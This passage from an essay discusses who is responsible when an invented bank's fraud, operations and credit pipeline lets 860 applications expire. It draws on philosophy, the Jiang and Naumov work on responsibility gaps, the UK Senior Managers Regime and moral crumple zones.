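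Some critics say that talk of a company's beliefs and aims is only shorthand for what its members think. List replies that an agent is anything that represents the world, has goals and acts on both, and that an organised company does this in its own right. Even if List is right, moral blame may add little, since a court can order a bank to pay compensation without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

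Thompson's objection is more practical. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, and the consequences still fall on individuals. A fine on the bank would cost its shareholders money and might leave the queue unchanged. But Thompson objects only to holding the organisation alone responsible, and List holds that a group can be responsible in addition to its members, so the two positions are reasonably compatible. The bank owes the 860 applicants a remedy whatever the investigation finds about its managers.

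### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, starts from cases like this one, in which individually harmless actions combine to cause harm. He argues that the usual focus on intentions makes such harms almost impossible to recognise as ethical problems, because nobody intended them. His alternative draws on strict liability, the legal rule that someone can be liable for damage without having been careless, and on the way engineers train neural networks by passing errors back through every layer.

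1. Identify the harm, which here is the closure of 860 applications.
2. Identify everyone who contributed to it, which means the fraud, operations and credit teams.
3. Treat each contributor as fully responsible by default, unless it can show that it was not involved.
4. Change the system, and repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

Two Dutch court cases show how the default can vary. Dutch cyclists may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948 the country's Supreme Court held all three cyclists riding abreast fully responsible, because any of them could easily have put it right. In 1931, when four boats were moored side by side where the limit was three, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

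The bank's teams are more like the cyclists. The fraud team could refer fewer people, and the credit team could wait 60 days. If operations took files in the order they arrived, every referred applicant would wait about 16 days on average, well within the limit. That is probably the easiest of the three changes, so a bank following the boat case might start there.

Holding people responsible for something they neither intended nor foresaw can seem unfair, and Floridi concedes that it sometimes is. In other cases, he thinks it matters that everyone knows the rule in advance, as Dutch cyclists do. The main purpose is then to make people look out for one another's mistakes, not to punish them. A credit team that expected to share responsibility for every closed file would have had a reason to ask why so many were expiring.

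Floridi also recognises that the rule could make people too cautious. A fraud team with full responsibility for wrongful delays might approve files it should have checked, or the bank might stop advertising to recent arrivals to avoid the problem. He suggests adjusting each contributor's share of responsibility to how easily it could have avoided the harm. He adds that a junior employee may not be able to challenge a bad policy as safely as a successful executive can. This adjustment seems right, but it brings back the questions about individual knowledge and power that the default was meant to avoid.

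### When nobody could have guaranteed a different result

Computer scientists have made one notion of responsibility precise enough to prove theorems about. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider a process in which each participant acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did. A participant is responsible for a bad outcome if:

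1. the bad outcome happened, and
2. given what the earlier participants had done, she had an action that would have prevented it no matter what the later ones did.

The definition comes from the principle that a person is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov take the wording from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, although List notes that Frankfurt argued against the principle. The principle is still a useful test of who had enough power.

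Take a simpler pipeline, in which a good borrower gets a loan only if the fraud, credit and pricing teams all say yes.

| Team that wrongly says no | Who could have guaranteed a loan? |
|---|---|
| Fraud | Nobody. The fraud team couldn't rule out a later refusal, and the other teams never saw the file |
| Credit | Nobody. The pricing team might have refused, and the fraud team had already done all it could |
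| Pricing | The pricing team |

The first two rows are responsibility gaps. Jiang and Naumov's example has the same structure. In many US states, a prisoner on death row can get clemency only if both a board and the governor agree. If the board says no, it couldn't have guaranteed clemency by saying yes, and the governor can't overrule it. The gap remains if the governor decides first, because either side can block clemency but neither can grant it alone.

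When the bank lends to a fraudster, all three teams are responsible, because any of them could have stopped the loan by saying no. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that it leads to a "circle of blame". The bank can therefore question all three teams about such a loan, whereas it often has no team to question about a wrongful refusal.

The case of the recent arrivals looks like diffusion too, since each team could have made a change that would have prevented most of the closures, but none of them knew that. Naumov and Tao discuss a game in which Bob must draw one of two straws without seeing which is longer. He could have drawn the other straw, but it would be odd to blame him. Naumov and Tao therefore look for a definition of responsibility that also requires a person to know how to prevent the outcome. By that definition, the three teams are not responsible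 and the gap reappears.

Naumov and Tao also studied processes in which everyone knows what has happened so far. They proved that such a process has no gaps, meaning someone is responsible for every result, including approvals, if and only if every path through it includes a point at which one person can settle the matter either way. They call this an "elected dictatorship". A bank could create one by having an appeals officer make the final decision on every file, with the power to grant a loan that any team had refused. If the officer saw only the files that reach pricing, the earlier gaps would remain.

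We can also ask who is responsible for the gap itself. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. The reviewer is responsible if the organisers assigned one; otherwise, the chair is responsible for there being nobody to blame. This responsibility for a gap is a second level, and further levels cover any gaps that remain. They proved that in a process with *n* participants who each act once in order, someone is always responsible at one of the first *n* levels. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, also found that gaps disappear once we count the higher levels.

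In the three-stage pipeline, a fraud team that wrongly refuses an applicant is responsible only at the third level, for the fact that nobody is responsible at the second. Second-level responsibility is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible for the harm itself. The fraud team's third-level responsibility would be little help to the applicant. The second level is more useful because it describes an executive who never put anyone in charge.

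### How hard it is to find the gaps

Jiang and Naumov's main result is about how hard it is to check a process for gaps. Checking means asking whether, for *every* way a bad outcome can happen, *some* participant had an action that would have prevented it for *every* choice the later participants could make. Questions of this "every, some, every" form make up a class called Π₃, the third level of a hierarchy that sorts problems by how often they switch between "every" and "some".

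They proved that checking for gaps is complete for this class, meaning it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no method can quickly check every possible process for gaps. Checking for diffusion is one level easier. Oddly, checking that a process has neither problem is also one level easier than checking for gaps alone.

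This matters less than it might seem for a bank with a few dozen models, because the theorem is about the hardest cases and how the work grows with size. If 30 models each give a yes or no, there are about 1.07 billion combinations, which an ordinary computer can work through. If each model could give one of ten scores, there would be 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Jiang and Naumov note that once someone has written out every combination, checking is fast relative to the size of the list. The difficulty applies to processes described by a compact formula. But many pipelines are simple enough to need no search. If a loan requires a yes from two or more teams and nobody can overrule a refusal, the table above shows a gap, however many stages there are.

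de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite the theorem to argue that governance can't rest on exhaustive checking alone. Their conclusion is sensible, but a bank has more ordinary reasons to accept it. Someone would first have to write down every model, rule and override exactly, agree on which outcomes count as bad, and start again whenever a team retrained a model. The theorem also doesn't show how common gaps are in real banks, or whether the people in a gap-free process know enough to use their power.

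### The UK Senior Managers Regime

UK law requires firms to assign responsibilities to named senior managers in advance, which is meant to prevent gaps at the top. Since 2016, banks have had to get a regulator's approval for their most senior managers, give each one a written statement of responsibilities, and keep a map of how these fit together. If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the manager responsible for that part of the business, but they have to show that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

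In the invented case, the regulator would have to decide whose part of the business the exclusion of recent arrivals fell under. Banks must put a senior manager in charge of each activity and business area, so fraud, operations and credit would each have one. But the exclusion comes from the way these three activities fit together, and each manager could point to an approved standard and a successful review as evidence of reasonable steps. The PRA also expects banks covered by its model risk principles to make a senior manager responsible for the overall framework. That person is responsible for how the bank manages its models, which isn't the same as being responsible for what happens to a group of customers.

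In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The penalty, one of the best known under the regime, was for his own conduct, so the regulators did not have to divide responsibility among several people.

The second is closer to the problem here. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new IT system in 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts. A supplier had done much of the work. The PRA found that Abarca hadn't made sure TSB properly assessed the supplier's abilities or got enough assurance that it was ready. A manager can therefore be at fault for accepting someone else's assurance too easily. By the same reasoning, a head of credit who relied on the 95.7% figure without asking about the other 4.3% might have a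 case to answer. But overseeing the supplier was part of Abarca's job, whereas a head of credit usually has no authority over operations.

The government and regulators are now simplifying the regime. The law firm HFW's briefing *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that they want to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability, and that the later reforms need new legislation. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) notes that firms widely wanted the system simplified without losing its benefits.

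Some of the changes will make little difference here. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes a proposal to cut the deadline for approving managers from three months to two, but the FCA (2026) says it already decides 94.7% of applications within two months.

The first phase, which mostly took effect on 24 April 2026, matters more. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists changes to the statements of responsibilities and the maps, among other things. Less paperwork needn't mean less accountability, but a supervisor would use these documents to notice that nobody owns a result that crosses three teams, so making them less detailed or less current would be a loss.

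### Whether a named owner can change anything

Banks commonly divide control into "three lines". The business teams own their risks, the risk and compliance functions set standards and challenge them, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board. This stops people from marking their own work. But it doesn't help much with the recent arrivals if all three lines are organised by model. The business would own three models, the risk function would validate each one, and audit would confirm that the validations took place. Audit can look anywhere in the bank, so it is well placed to follow customers from one team to the next, but it can't take charge of the result without losing its independence.

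A bank could fill this gap in responsibility by naming an owner for each important customer outcome, such as "good borrowers get an affordable loan". This role is close to Thompson's overseer, provided it is a real job and not just a title added to someone's existing job. He notes that in failed organisations, the people who knew about a defect often lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power often didn't know about it. Naming an owner gives someone a reason to look for defects, but she also needs the authority to fix them.

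Suppose the outcome owner finds the 860 closed files and asks operations to take applications in order of arrival. The more profitable customers would then wait 16 days instead of 5. If 3% of those 1,900 applicants gave up, the bank would lose 57 of its better prospects so that 860 people could get a decision. The outcome owner would probably accept that trade, but a head of operations whose bonus depends on revenue might not. Black and colleagues found in interviews that fair lending staff in US firms could usually only advise in such a dispute. An owner who can only advise may not even be able to see the problem because, as Kurshan and colleagues pointed out, other business lines own the data.

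An outcome owner without power may be worse than no owner. An article on AIhub describes the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The article adds that people in this position often prevent failures, while the machine gets the credit for reliability. The outcome owner might spend her time rescuing individual files from the back of the queue. The figures would improve, so nobody would see a reason to change the queue, and she would be blamed for the files she missed.

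To avoid this, the bank would have to give her access to every team's results by group and the authority to stop or change another team's model. But if she can order the fraud team to refer fewer people, she shares responsibility with that team for the fraud that gets through.
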